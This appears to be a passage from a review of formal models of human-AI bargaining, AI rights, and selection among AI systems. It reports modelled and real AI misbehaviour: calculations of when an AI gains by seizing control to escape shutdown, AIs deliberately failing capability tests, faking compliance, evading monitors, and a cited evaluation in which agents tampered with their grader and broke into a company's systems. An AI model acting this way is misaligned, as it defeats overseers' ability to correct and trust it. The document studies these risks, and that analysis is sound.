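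A single contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because no one would be left to enforce it after a breach. The protection comes instead from the value of a long series of small trades. Suppose, for illustration, that peace without trade is worth 3,000 to each side, that a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, and that trade adds 100 a year for each side. If both discount the future at 4% a year, the future trade is worth 2,500 today, which makes peace worth 5,500, more than an attack. If trade added less than 80 a year, attacking would be worth more.

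Even at 100 a year, a side that holds back while the other attacks still gets nothing, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace. Which one comes about depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein think law would matter here too, as a Schelling point, an outcome that people settle on because they expect others to.

Their argument covers AIs strong enough to have a chance of escaping human control but too weak to be sure of winning a war. They exclude much stronger systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking. They add that comparative advantage could keep human work useful even to a superintelligent AI for a long time, so the argument might apply to it too. But an AI choosing between trade and seizure would compare the value of people's work with the value of the land, energy and computers people hold. Even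 if human work remained worth buying, it could be worth less than what the AI could take.

Barnett (2024) defended the proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes objected that whatever the law permits, an AI that wants something beyond it will look for devious ways to get it. Barnett replied that rational parties usually find bargains that are better than fighting, and that most possible goals give an AI no reason to break well-designed laws. For example, an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips has a motive to hide its goal and escape if it has no rights. If it has rights, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly, and theft would put that at risk.

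Byrnes answered that an AI that gains from owning property may gain more if it also secretly starts a pandemic. In his example, the AI would double its wealth if the people it works with fell ill and died, and it would have a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if getting caught cost it everything, it would come out 20% ahead on average.

This objection holds even if most AIs behave well, since one pandemic is enough. Salib and Goldstein would answer that an AI with property has something a court can take away. In Byrnes's example, raising the chance of detection from 40% to above 50% would make the crime unprofitable, so someone has to be able to identify which AI committed it.

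### Identifying the AI that made the deal

A court cannot enforce a contract against a party it cannot identify, and AIs are unusually hard to identify. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant in 2030 that offers to speed up the internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and hires many cheap agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because at least one of the agents has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many separate AIs took part.

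Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity links each action to a responsible human, while thick identity picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on thick identity, because fining the wrong AI does not deter misbehavior.

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI can legally act for it only by presenting the corporation's secure digital certificate, which makes clear who is bound by a contract. The managing AI can give its subordinates limited permissions under the same certificate.

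Thick identity would emerge over time. An AI needs money and compute to achieve anything, so a manager risks losing the A-corp's resources if it shares control with an AI that has different goals. Careless A-corps would go bankrupt, and those that survived would behave like single agents with something to lose. This depends on AIs having no easier way to get compute. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

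Human ownership makes it easy to find someone to hold responsible, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument for AI rights. If owners can withdraw an A-corp's money or wind it up whenever they like, its AI managers are almost as exposed as an AI that a company can delete. Removing that power would give the AIs the security that Salib and Goldstein want for them, but the owners would lose much of their control.

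### When an AI would rather fight

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derived a condition for peace from the AI's own calculation. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period, and in each period humans shut it down with probability p. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so a far-sighted AI has a γ close to 1. It can pay a one-off cost C to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. Fighting pays if C is less than

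C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

For an AI with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of being shut down each period, running forever after a takeover is worth 99 periods' reward, and cooperating until humans shut it down is worth 50.25. The AI would therefore give up as many as 48 periods' reward to be safe from shutdown. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9, would give up fewer than four even if the risk were 10%.

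A peaceful equilibrium exists only if the AI would lose by fighting. If it would gain, or even break even, humans who know this will try to shut it down first. An AI that values human authority highly enough meets this condition, because it would lose a great deal by seizing control. However, humans would also need to know that it had these values, and Saklakov points out that checking a complex agent's incentives may be computationally intractable.

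In this model, trade is reward that the AI would lose by fighting. In the far-sighted case, if the AI would lose nothing else by taking over, it would have to get about twice as much reward with humans as without them for peace to be the better choice.

The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which overstates the value of fighting. If the attempt worked only half the time and failure meant shutdown, it would be worth 49.5 before subtracting the losses from fighting, less than the 50.25 from cooperating. The AI in this model would fight only because it fears shutdown, so if p were zero it would not fight even if fighting involved no losses. Salib and Goldstein's AI also wants the resources that humans use, so a promise never to shut it down would not satisfy it.

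### Peace on worse terms

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that a peaceful bargain between humans and AI could leave one side worse off than before the two met. Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, and this can be worse than what it had originally. For example, a shopkeeper may pay protection money because the gang would otherwise burn down the shop. Both sides keep to the arrangement, but the shopkeeper was better off before the gang arrived. Mohseni therefore tests for mutualism, the biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners. This requires humans to end up better off than they were before AI, and the AI to end up better off than it would be without humans.

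In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and their welfare is

u = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their welfare is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises s. Since welfare depends only on s times x, humans can match life before AI with a share of 1/s. If s is 5, they need 0.2 of the resources.

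The AI has a goal of its own. Its output towards that goal is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as humans receive enough to sustain their labour and institutions. If they receive less, output falls to θκ(1 − x), where θ is the AI's independence. The AI's payoff is

(1 − α) × output + α × u,

where α is its alignment. At α = 0 the AI gives humans resources only in return for what they supply. The two sides then reach a Nash bargain, which maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement points, with more weight on the side that has more bargaining power.

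### What trade can protect

Suppose an AI doesn't care about people at all and s is 5. If it keeps all the resources and works alone, it produces θκ. If it gives humans the 0.2 they need, it keeps 0.8 of the resources at full productivity and produces 0.8κ. Both sides can therefore gain only if θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.7, any human share between 0.2 and 0.3 leaves both better off. At θ = 0.85, no share does, because the AI would do better alone. The limit on θ is lower if sustaining human work takes more than 0.2 of the resources.

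Trade stops protecting people when AI becomes independent of them. AI's capability cancels out because it appears on both sides of this comparison. An AI a million times as capable as today's could still afford to pay people well if it needed them for half its output. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of AI's labour, chips and power still depends on humans, as well as how capable AI is.

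Humans may end up worse off than they were before AI even when a deal that benefits both sides is possible. Suppose humans would lose half their pre-AI welfare if negotiations failed, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. With s at 5, the AI can offer humans a share of about 0.08, which leaves them with half their pre-AI welfare. They will accept because they have no better alternative, even if the AI depends on them heavily. Mohseni checked 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but bargaining without any alignment produced one in only 37%. These figures reflect the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

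Competition between AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but only to 1 − θ, which is all that human cooperation is worth to the AIs. This limit falls to zero as the AIs become independent. The same limit applies to gains from comparative advantage, which implies that people add something, so θ is below 1. But people keep their old standard of living only if they add more than the share they need.

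Humans also have leverage from the damage they could do if bargaining failed, which Mohseni measures as a fraction of the AI's full output. If the AI is not aligned, humans can stay above their old standard of living only if this fraction and the AI's dependence on them, 1 − θ, add up to more than the share they need. When the AI is fully independent and s is 5, humans must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. They might then live well, but the AI would prefer a world without them and so would have a lasting reason to remove the threat.

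### How much alignment is enough

Once θ reaches 1, humans contribute nothing that the AI cannot supply itself, and every resource they receive is a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them. Alignment has to take over from trade. Suppose that the AI also has all the bargaining power and is deciding whether to give humans slightly more than 1/s. A small extra share costs it (1 − α)κ per unit in lost output and gains it α × s/e through its concern for human welfare. It gives more only if the gain exceeds the cost, so the alignment required is

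κ/(κ + s/e).

Mohseni also derived a minimum that holds however the two sides bargain, even if humans have all the bargaining power.

| Capability κ | Human productivity s | Share humans need | Required α if the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum α under any bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

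In the first two rows, AI becomes ten times as capable while human-held resources become no more productive, and the required alignment approaches 1. In the last two rows, s keeps pace with κ, and the required alignment stays at 0.73. The values of α depend on the units used for output and welfare, so an α of 0.84 doesn't mean that an AI is 84% aligned in any everyday sense. The trend towards 1 in the first two rows would appear in any fixed units.

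Training may also teach an AI to value a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. Its effective alignment is then lower than its nominal alignment. With an α of 0.9 and a stand-in that counts real welfare at only half weight, effective alignment is about 0.82.

### Promises and hidden abilities

The model so far compares separate stages of AI development, but AI would pass through them in order, and humans could try to stop along the way. Mohseni adds this option, so humans can either halt AI development and keep today's agreement or let AI become more capable and independent. They halt if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off. Often both sides would have preferred to continue on terms that shared the gains, but they face the commitment problem because AI, as the rising party, cannot credibly promise those terms.

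Moderate alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In Mohseni's numerical example, humans halt the AI wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations when it has no alignment, and in 86% when its alignment, α, is 0.8. This happens because a more aligned AI treats people better now, which gives them more to lose later. The wasteful halts disappear only when α passes about 0.995. A binding promise would also prevent them, but it would have to hold an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Humans would get better terms by securing the promise early, while they still have leverage.

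To halt an AI at the right time, people need to know how capable it is. Suppose they cannot tell which AIs are aligned, so they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A capable AI then does better by failing its tests on purpose, as long as it loses little by hiding its abilities and is unlikely to be caught. This is true of both aligned and misaligned AIs, since both lose if humans halt them. Evaluations would then reveal little about capability, and catching an AI hiding its abilities would not show that it was misaligned. This result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because otherwise humans would not trust a poor test score. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone. A reliable test of alignment would also help, because an aligned AI that could prove its alignment would have less reason to hide its abilities.

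### Variants that keep more for themselves

These results treat the AI as a single party, but there would be many AIs, and people would copy some more than others. Mohseni assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, so an aligned variant that gives 20% of its resources to humans grows more slowly than a misaligned one that gives nothing. To prevent this, the expected penalty for misaligned variants (the chance of detection times the fraction of resources confiscated) must be at least 20%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, they must confiscate at least 40% of what those variants hold. It also counts as a penalty when a developer retires a model or a customer stops using it.

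If the monitors are AIs from the same population, there is a tipping point. Suppose they would catch half of the misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned, and confiscate 80% of what they find. The expected penalty starts at 0.4 but falls as misaligned AIs make up more of the monitors. Misaligned variants die out if they are less than half of the population and take over if they are more than half. Monitors from outside the population would avoid this particular failure.

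One well-aligned AI could not make up for others that are less aligned. Every AI that cares about humans benefits when another AI supports them, so each would rather leave that to others. Those that give humans resources keep less and grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources is less aligned than an AI acting alone would need to be, the human share eventually falls until humans are no better off than they were before AI.

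Mohseni also simulated a transition in which capability rises a thousandfold while AI becomes fully independent. Four-fifths of the AIs started with an alignment of at least 0.99. Average human welfare fell below its old level three-quarters of the way through the transition without selection among the AIs, and less than a third of the way through with fast selection. Mohseni assumed that evaluation gets worse as AI improves. If evaluation keeps up, welfare stays above its old level for longer.

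### Who holds the leverage

Even when AI depends on humans, most humans may have no leverage. Suppose an AI needs electricians and can choose between two equally good groups. If one group asks for more than its disagreement point (what it would get if bargaining failed), the other can undercut it, and the price falls until neither gains anything from the deal. This could happen even if the AI depended entirely on human electricians. To gain leverage, the electricians would need to control the supply together, as a union or cartel might.

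Chips and data centres can be a chokepoint of this kind, but the benefit goes to whoever controls them. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. Even with no alignment, this group stays above its old standard of living until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority matched the 5% in both, it would also need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. Whether the assumption is realistic depends largely on how the people who control computing treat everyone else.

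### Whether the assumptions hold

The claim that required alignment approaches 1 depends on the AI having insatiable goals. As an AI with such goals becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans would get from the same unit. In Mohseni's parameter search, alignment of 0.9 or more was necessary in 42% of cases when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it did not. More resources would help an AI pursue many open-ended goals, but their value to the AI may not keep growing relative to their value to humans. For example, an AI that wanted to prove a particular theorem might have little use for more resources once it had the proof.

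Growth could also make people easier to support, as in the rows of the table where s rises with κ. Mohseni doubts that this can continue, because people need some minimum of land, food and energy. But that minimum could still be a tiny part of a much larger economy. Growth therefore weakens the claim that near-perfect alignment is necessary, though an indifferent AI would still have no reason to give up even a small amount of resources to support people.

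It is also an assumption that human leverage will fall. Economists who study full automation expect AI to depend less and less on human work, but new tasks for people could keep appearing. Humans' ability to damage AI also need not fade just because AI gets more capable. Destroying a fixed number of data centres would do proportionally less damage as the system grew, but disabling a third of them would cause the same proportional loss however productive each one became. Humans would find it hard to keep that ability against an AI that wanted to remove it.

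Barnett replies, in Mohseni's summary, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the AI attacks partly because humans might shut it down, and a fully independent AI might have little to fear from them. If it could get all it wanted without touching anything people use, people could live as they did before even if bargaining failed. Mohseni accepts this, but the reply fails if the AI wants the same land and energy as people do. Even without hostility, it could outbid them for these resources, as Noah Smith warned.

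An AI with modest goals could easily satisfy people who care only about consumption. But people may also want the power to correct it. Suppose that human welfare depends half on consumption and half on control, that the AI would otherwise fully achieve its goal, and that people with full control would correct it half the time. If the AI has all the bargaining power, its degree of alignment, α, must be at least 0.5 for it to accept human control. If people would correct it 90% of the time, α must be at least 0.64. An AI therefore needs to be more aligned to accept more effective oversight, and one that provides for people's consumption could still have a reason to disempower them.

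Law could protect people after they lost their leverage, as Robin Hanson hoped, but somebody would have to enforce it. If AIs enforced it, the outcome would depend on their alignment, and a law built into each AI as a constraint would itself be a form of alignment. If AI remained a tool with no goals of its own, everyone else would be bargaining with the people who controlled it, and α would measure how much those people cared about everyone else.

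### Mitochondria and horses

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside most complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, so the host now controls them, but it keeps them because it needs what they do. Mohseni gives the counterexample of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that acquired another way to do the mitochondria's essential work and then lost them. This fits the model's prediction for a partner the stronger side no longer needs.

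Working horses were in a similar position. Tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Unlike horses, people today own property, can organize and have a say in whether anyone builds AI. They could use these advantages to secure terms before AI becomes independent.

Many of the remaining horses do no essential work, and their owners keep them for sport or out of affection. In Mohseni's terms, care has replaced exchange. But the owners also decide where the horses live and whether they breed, and an AI that felt affection for the people it kept might make the same decisions for them.

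## Competition and selection among AI systems

An AI that supports people out of affection could still lose out to variants that give them nothing, as in Mohseni's model, unless those variants face some penalty. Markets might impose one without anyone planning it, because customers stop paying for AI that doesn't serve them.

### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea in a model economy where machines help build the next machines. Hardware and electricity produce output, which can be either consumer goods or new hardware. The electricity supply is fixed. Hardware lasts one period, so some output must always go into replacing it.

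Suppose H units of hardware produce 2√H units of output. People can consume the most when there is one unit of hardware, which produces 2 units of output. One of these replaces the hardware and people consume the other. The largest stock of hardware the economy can sustain is four units, but replacing it takes all 4 units of output and leaves nothing for people.

Each machine in the model is a unit of hardware running an AI, and a single number, h, describes the AI. The machine uses its first h units of output to make copies of itself, software included, and turns the rest into consumer goods. A machine with h = 1 replaces itself exactly once, which is efficient. One with h = 1.1 makes 1.1 copies if it has enough electricity. People can't rewrite the software, but firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

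If buyers know every machine's h, prices can protect consumption. Suppose machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. A firm that owns one earns nothing from extra copies, so it gives the machine too little electricity to make them, and such machines never spread. But if all machines sold at the same price, firms would run them all equally and the self-copying ones would multiply, even though everyone could identify them. Ely and Szentes prove that protective prices exist, but not that a market would arrive at them.

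If buyers know nothing about the software, there can be only one price, and every machine gets the same amount of electricity. The machines that copy themselves most then take over. In the only evolutionarily stable equilibrium, all that machines produce is more machines.

### Why small deviations escape

The realistic case lies between these two. Before buying a machine, people see a noisy count of how many copies its parent made, which can be wrong by at most a. In the efficient equilibrium every machine makes one copy, so any reading between 1 − a and 1 + a looks normal. Ely and Szentes suppose the harshest possible treatment of a deviant machine, in which buyers destroy all its offspring whenever its reading falls outside that range. Even then, the deviant's numbers multiply in each generation by

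h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. The first factor is the number of copies and the second is the chance of passing inspection.

Suppose the error is at most 0.1, and its likelihood falls in a straight line from a peak at zero error to nothing at 0.1. A machine with h = 1.05 fails inspection one time in eight. Its numbers multiply by 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, so it dies out. A machine with h = 1.01 fails only one time in 200. Its numbers multiply by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it spreads. Its deviation is five times smaller than the first machine's, but its risk of detection is 25 times smaller. However accurate the inspection, a small enough deviation gains more than it risks. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable equilibrium has zero human consumption.

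More accurate inspection still slows the spread of deviants. In this example, the fastest-spreading deviants double their numbers in about 140 generations. If inspection were ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 generations.

### What the result depends on

The proof requires errors near the limit to be vanishingly rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with h = 1.01 would make 1% more copies but fail inspection 5% of the time, and buyers who destroyed its offspring could contain it. The assumption is reasonable because measurement errors usually tail off, but some imperfect inspection that violates it would work.

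Buyers in the model also see only one reading. If they kept records of a whole line of machines, a hundred readings would reduce the typical error in the average to about 0.004, enough to detect a line that averaged 1.01. Ely and Szentes also do not trace the path from the efficient economy to the disastrous one. They show that rare deviants can invade the first but not the second if prices stay the same. People who noticed goods disappearing from shops would have time and reason to change how they bought machines.

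The most important assumption may be that nobody writes new software. In the zero-consumption equilibrium, electricity is free and machines are worthless, so anyone who could write an AI that made consumer goods, and could recognise it afterwards, would earn a large profit. The equilibrium lasts because nobody in the model can do this.

In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) approached the same problem by asking when markets with autonomous AI would still be efficient. Economists' First Welfare Theorem holds that complete competitive markets leave no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier proved a version for economies in which AI makes decisions. This version requires prices or institutions that deal with AI agents whose goals differ from their owners', manipulation of people's choices, and the checking of what AI systems do. Ely and Szentes's buyers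 have no such means of checking AI systems.

### Helping people as insurance

Selection could also favour AI that helps people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from Samuel Butler's conjecture that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. They point out that dependence alone isn't enough for selection to favour helpful AI, because if an AI's help makes humanity richer and better able to maintain machines, its selfish rivals benefit too, without helping. Helpful AI gains an advantage only if people treat it better than other AI.

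Helpful AI systems get their advantage from shared failures. Copies of one AI use the same software and often the same infrastructure, so a fault or a power shortage can stop them all at once. If people then restore the systems that helped them, a helpful AI recovers after the failure, which can make up for its slower growth in normal times.

An instance in the model is a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a standard AI. A lineage is a set of instances with the same inherited behaviour, such as a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from a few months to a year. In each generation, an instance is either aligned, and provides a service to people, or self-directed, and puts everything into replicating itself.

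| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f_A | Aligned share: the probability that an instance in the lineage acts in the aligned way |
| p | Probability that a generation brings a shared failure |
| m | New instances that a self-directed instance finances in a normal generation |
| c | Fraction of m that an aligned instance gives up |
| s | Targeting accuracy: the probability that people help an aligned instance (they help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s) |
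| r | 2s − 1, the gap between those two probabilities |
| B | Reward to a helped instance in a normal generation, as a fraction of m |
| h_H | Instances that human help restores after a failure, for each instance helped |
| h_A | Instances that each instance restores without people |
| M | AI generations in one human generation, between 25 and 120 |

These give the average number of successors each instance leaves.

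| | Shared failure | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | x_a1 = s·h_H + h_A | x_a2 = m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | x_b1 = (1 − s)h_H + h_A | x_b2 = m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

To find how fast a whole lineage grows, average the two entries in a column, giving the aligned one a weight of f_A and the self-directed one the rest. Call the result g₁ for a shared failure and g₂ for a normal generation. Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

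I_A = p log g₁ + (1 − p) log g₂.

The logarithm makes near-extinction extremely costly, as it is for a real population. If s is above one half and rB is below c, the aligned share that maximizes I_A is

f_A* = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any above 1 counted as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third subtracts what AI can restore for itself. If people help at random (s = 1/2), selection favours no alignment at all. If rB is at least c, the rewards in normal times already cover the cost of helping, and selection favours full alignment.

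### An example with numbers

Suppose failures come once in twenty generations on average (p = 0.05), helping people costs a tenth of normal growth (c = 0.10), and people direct their help correctly 98% of the time (s = 0.98). They give no rewards in normal times, and AI can't restore itself. Then r is 0.96 and

f_A* = 0.05/0.10 − 0.95 × 0.02/0.96 ≈ 0.48.

A mixture of alignment and self-direction does best, as three lineages show over nineteen normal generations and one failure. Each lineage's final size is given as a percentage of what it would be if helping people didn't reduce its growth and people restored it completely after the failure. The fully self-directed lineage ends at 2%, because the failure destroys nearly all of it. The fully aligned lineage ends at 13%, because helping reduces its growth in all nineteen normal generations. The lineage with an aligned share of 0.48 ends at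 19%.

The share of alignment that selection favours falls as AI gets better at repairing itself. It is about 0.23 when AI's own restoration capacity is a quarter of the human capacity, and zero once AI's capacity reaches about 0.49 of the human capacity. AI therefore stops gaining from helpfulness well before it can do without people. Even if AI can't restore itself, selection favours any alignment only if people direct their help correctly more than 74% of the time.

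Regular rewards work much better than rescue. In the same example, a bonus of about 10.4% of normal growth for the instances people help would make full alignment the winning behaviour. Ordinary commerce would provide this bonus if customers paid extra for AI that treats them well and could tell which AI that is.

The calculation assumes that instances act independently, so that one lineage can be 48% aligned. But copies of the same AI may all behave alike, a case Lo and Zhao also work out. Selection then favours either complete alignment or complete self-direction. With these numbers, it favours alignment until AI's own restoration capacity reaches about 0.13 of the human capacity, and self-direction after that.

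### How the insurance lapses

Growing autonomy is the most direct threat. If an AI lineage can protect itself either by helping people or by building its own repair systems, it will choose whichever gives more protection per unit of growth. In the example, each unit of growth spent on helping people adds 9.6 times h_H in restoration. As long as its own repair systems return less than this, the lineage does best by putting nothing into them. Once they return more, the aligned share drops at once to zero. Owners would see the AI's behaviour change suddenly, even though people were treating it as well as before.

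Human help can also run short because the number of AI instances grows. Suppose people can restore a million instances after a failure, and each instance can restore a tenth of itself. With a million instances, AI's own capacity is a tenth of human capacity. With about 4.9 million, that ratio reaches 0.49, and each instance gets too little human help for alignment to remain an advantage. If AI can keep growing without people, alignment loses that advantage permanently. But many repairs don't become scarce as AI grows, because one software patch can fix every copy.

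People may also stop checking which AI deserves help, because checking takes effort and someone who doesn't bother still enjoys the benefits of living among helpful AI. In Lo and Zhao's model, the habit of checking spreads or dies out among humans. If the benefits reach everyone equally, the habit dies out and AI alignment disappears too. In the example, selection favours any alignment only if at least about 51% of people check, even if AI can't restore itself. If those who check get some extra benefit, the habit can sustain itself, but only above a critical number of people. A tax-funded public inspectorate, like those for food safety, could avoid this problem, but Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out such institutions.

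### Enough alignment for people to survive

Some alignment may survive selection and still be too little for people. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

γ_H + Λ(ν)[f_A·β₊ − (1 − f_A)β₋].

Here γ_H is the growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. The sizes of the AI and human populations are N_A and N_H, and ν is their ratio, N_A/N_H. Λ(ν) measures how strongly AI affects people. It is zero when there is no AI and rises with ν towards a limit, Λ∞. When AI is very abundant, people keep growing in number only if the aligned share exceeds

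(β₋ − γ_H/Λ∞)/(β₊ + β₋).

If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, and AI's influence has no limit, people need an aligned share above one third. The 0.48 in the example is enough, but the margin is smaller. AI's own restoration capacity must stay below about 0.15 of the human capacity, instead of 0.49. If AI can't restore itself, people must direct their help correctly 87% of the time, instead of 74%. If AI can outgrow people without their help and the aligned share stays below what people need, the human population shrinks towards zero.

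Butler's conjecture holds in one case. If AI can't restore itself at all and human help declines as the population shrinks, AI cannot drive humanity to extinction. Fewer people make fewer repairs, so each failure destroys more of the AI and the pressure on people eases.

In intermediate cases, chance can decide the outcome. When a larger human population can repair more, the reason for alignment grows stronger as the population grows and weaker as it shrinks. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulated histories from the same starting point, varying only when failures occurred. In 52% of them, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early failures tended to help people by holding AI back while human capacity grew.

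All of this rests on assumed quantities, including p, which nobody can estimate without a record of shared failures. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with no rewards in normal times and no self-restoration. The favoured share exceeded what people needed in only 2.4% of them. Adding a normal-time reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. These percentages are not probabilities, but the comparison again suggests rewarding good behaviour routinely. The harm to people is also assumed, and self-directed AI would do less than the formula implies if it used land and energy nobody else wanted.

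### Alignment that rests on penalties

While people control which AI systems run, they can restrict the ones that misbehave. Lo and Zhao give an example in which real compliance reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking compliance reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time. A penalty that removes between about 12% and 56% of a misbehaving AI's growth favours real compliance. A lighter penalty favours open misbehaviour, and a heavier one favours faking, because false accusations then badly hurt honest systems while successful fakes are never accused.

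Some AI systems already behave somewhat like this. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Even genuine alignment persists only while something rewards it. Once restrictions end, the lineage with the highest long-run growth takes over, regardless of the mix of AI systems that existed under control. If people also stop distinguishing aligned from self-directed AI, and helping people reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per AI generation, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value within fifty AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

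The change is much slower if people keep directing their help well. In simulations of that case, the aligned share stayed at 0.87 or higher, on average, through the first human generation after control ended. It took 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run level, which was only 0.20 in one case. People could therefore find an AI population well behaved decades after lifting the restrictions and still be wrong about how it would eventually behave.

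### Can good values compete?

In both models, helping people puts an AI at a disadvantage that selfish AI avoids. In the July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values would be at a disadvantage even if developers could give AI any values they liked. Carlsmith distinguishes two sources of disadvantage that people often confuse. One is the difficulty of making an AI pursue a chosen goal, which better engineering could remove. The other is the goal itself. For example, an agent that refuses to lie has fewer options than one that lies freely, however well its developers built it.

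Under what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, an agent with good values can gather resources in the same way as a ruthless one and differ only in how it finally uses them, just as a charity can invest in the same shares as a miser. If so, good values would put an agent at little disadvantage in competing for resources.

Carlsmith thinks this may well be false. Some strategies involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent won't accept as means. A good agent may also have fragile humans to protect, and it may spend time on reflection or on making sure its successors share its values, while a careless rival does neither. The hardest case is an agent that wants growth for its own sake, which Carlsmith calls a locust. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would not do that, because it would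 want the galaxy's material for paperclips. Ely and Szentes's machine that makes only machines is a simple version of a locust.

Carlsmith proposes preventing such agents from arising or growing strong. He acknowledges that the powers needed to do this could also support a tyranny, or freeze a society so that it never learns anything. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need considerable constraint on competition.

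Several things could lessen the problem. A locust would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and win wars, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. If defending territory is easier than taking it, good agents could keep what they have, although Carlsmith distrusts anyone who is confident about warfare in space. There may also be no single ranking of competitors, because the winner can depend on the environment, just as a shark would beat a gorilla in water but not on land.

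### Breeding and natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development meets the standard conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, some variants do better than others, and new versions inherit features from old ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expected selfish AI. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection is the wrong comparison for AI as people develop it now.

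Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing and got obedient ones. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and at present developers decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI went feral and copied itself without supervision.

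This objection challenges the assumption in Ely and Szentes's model that people control the electricity and nobody controls the software. Developers who can compare, retrain and replace AI systems can select much more effectively than buyers who see only one noisy reading. But selecting for a measured trait also selects for any traits that tend to accompany it. Poultry breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs also got more aggressive birds, which injured their cage-mates. Deliberate selection therefore doesn't remove the problem of small deviations that people can't detect by inspection.

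The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised further doubts in 2026. They argue that farmers select animals for traits like milk and fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents in general. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that chess programs have no information about what they are or how they were trained, and expect companies to build AI that has this information.

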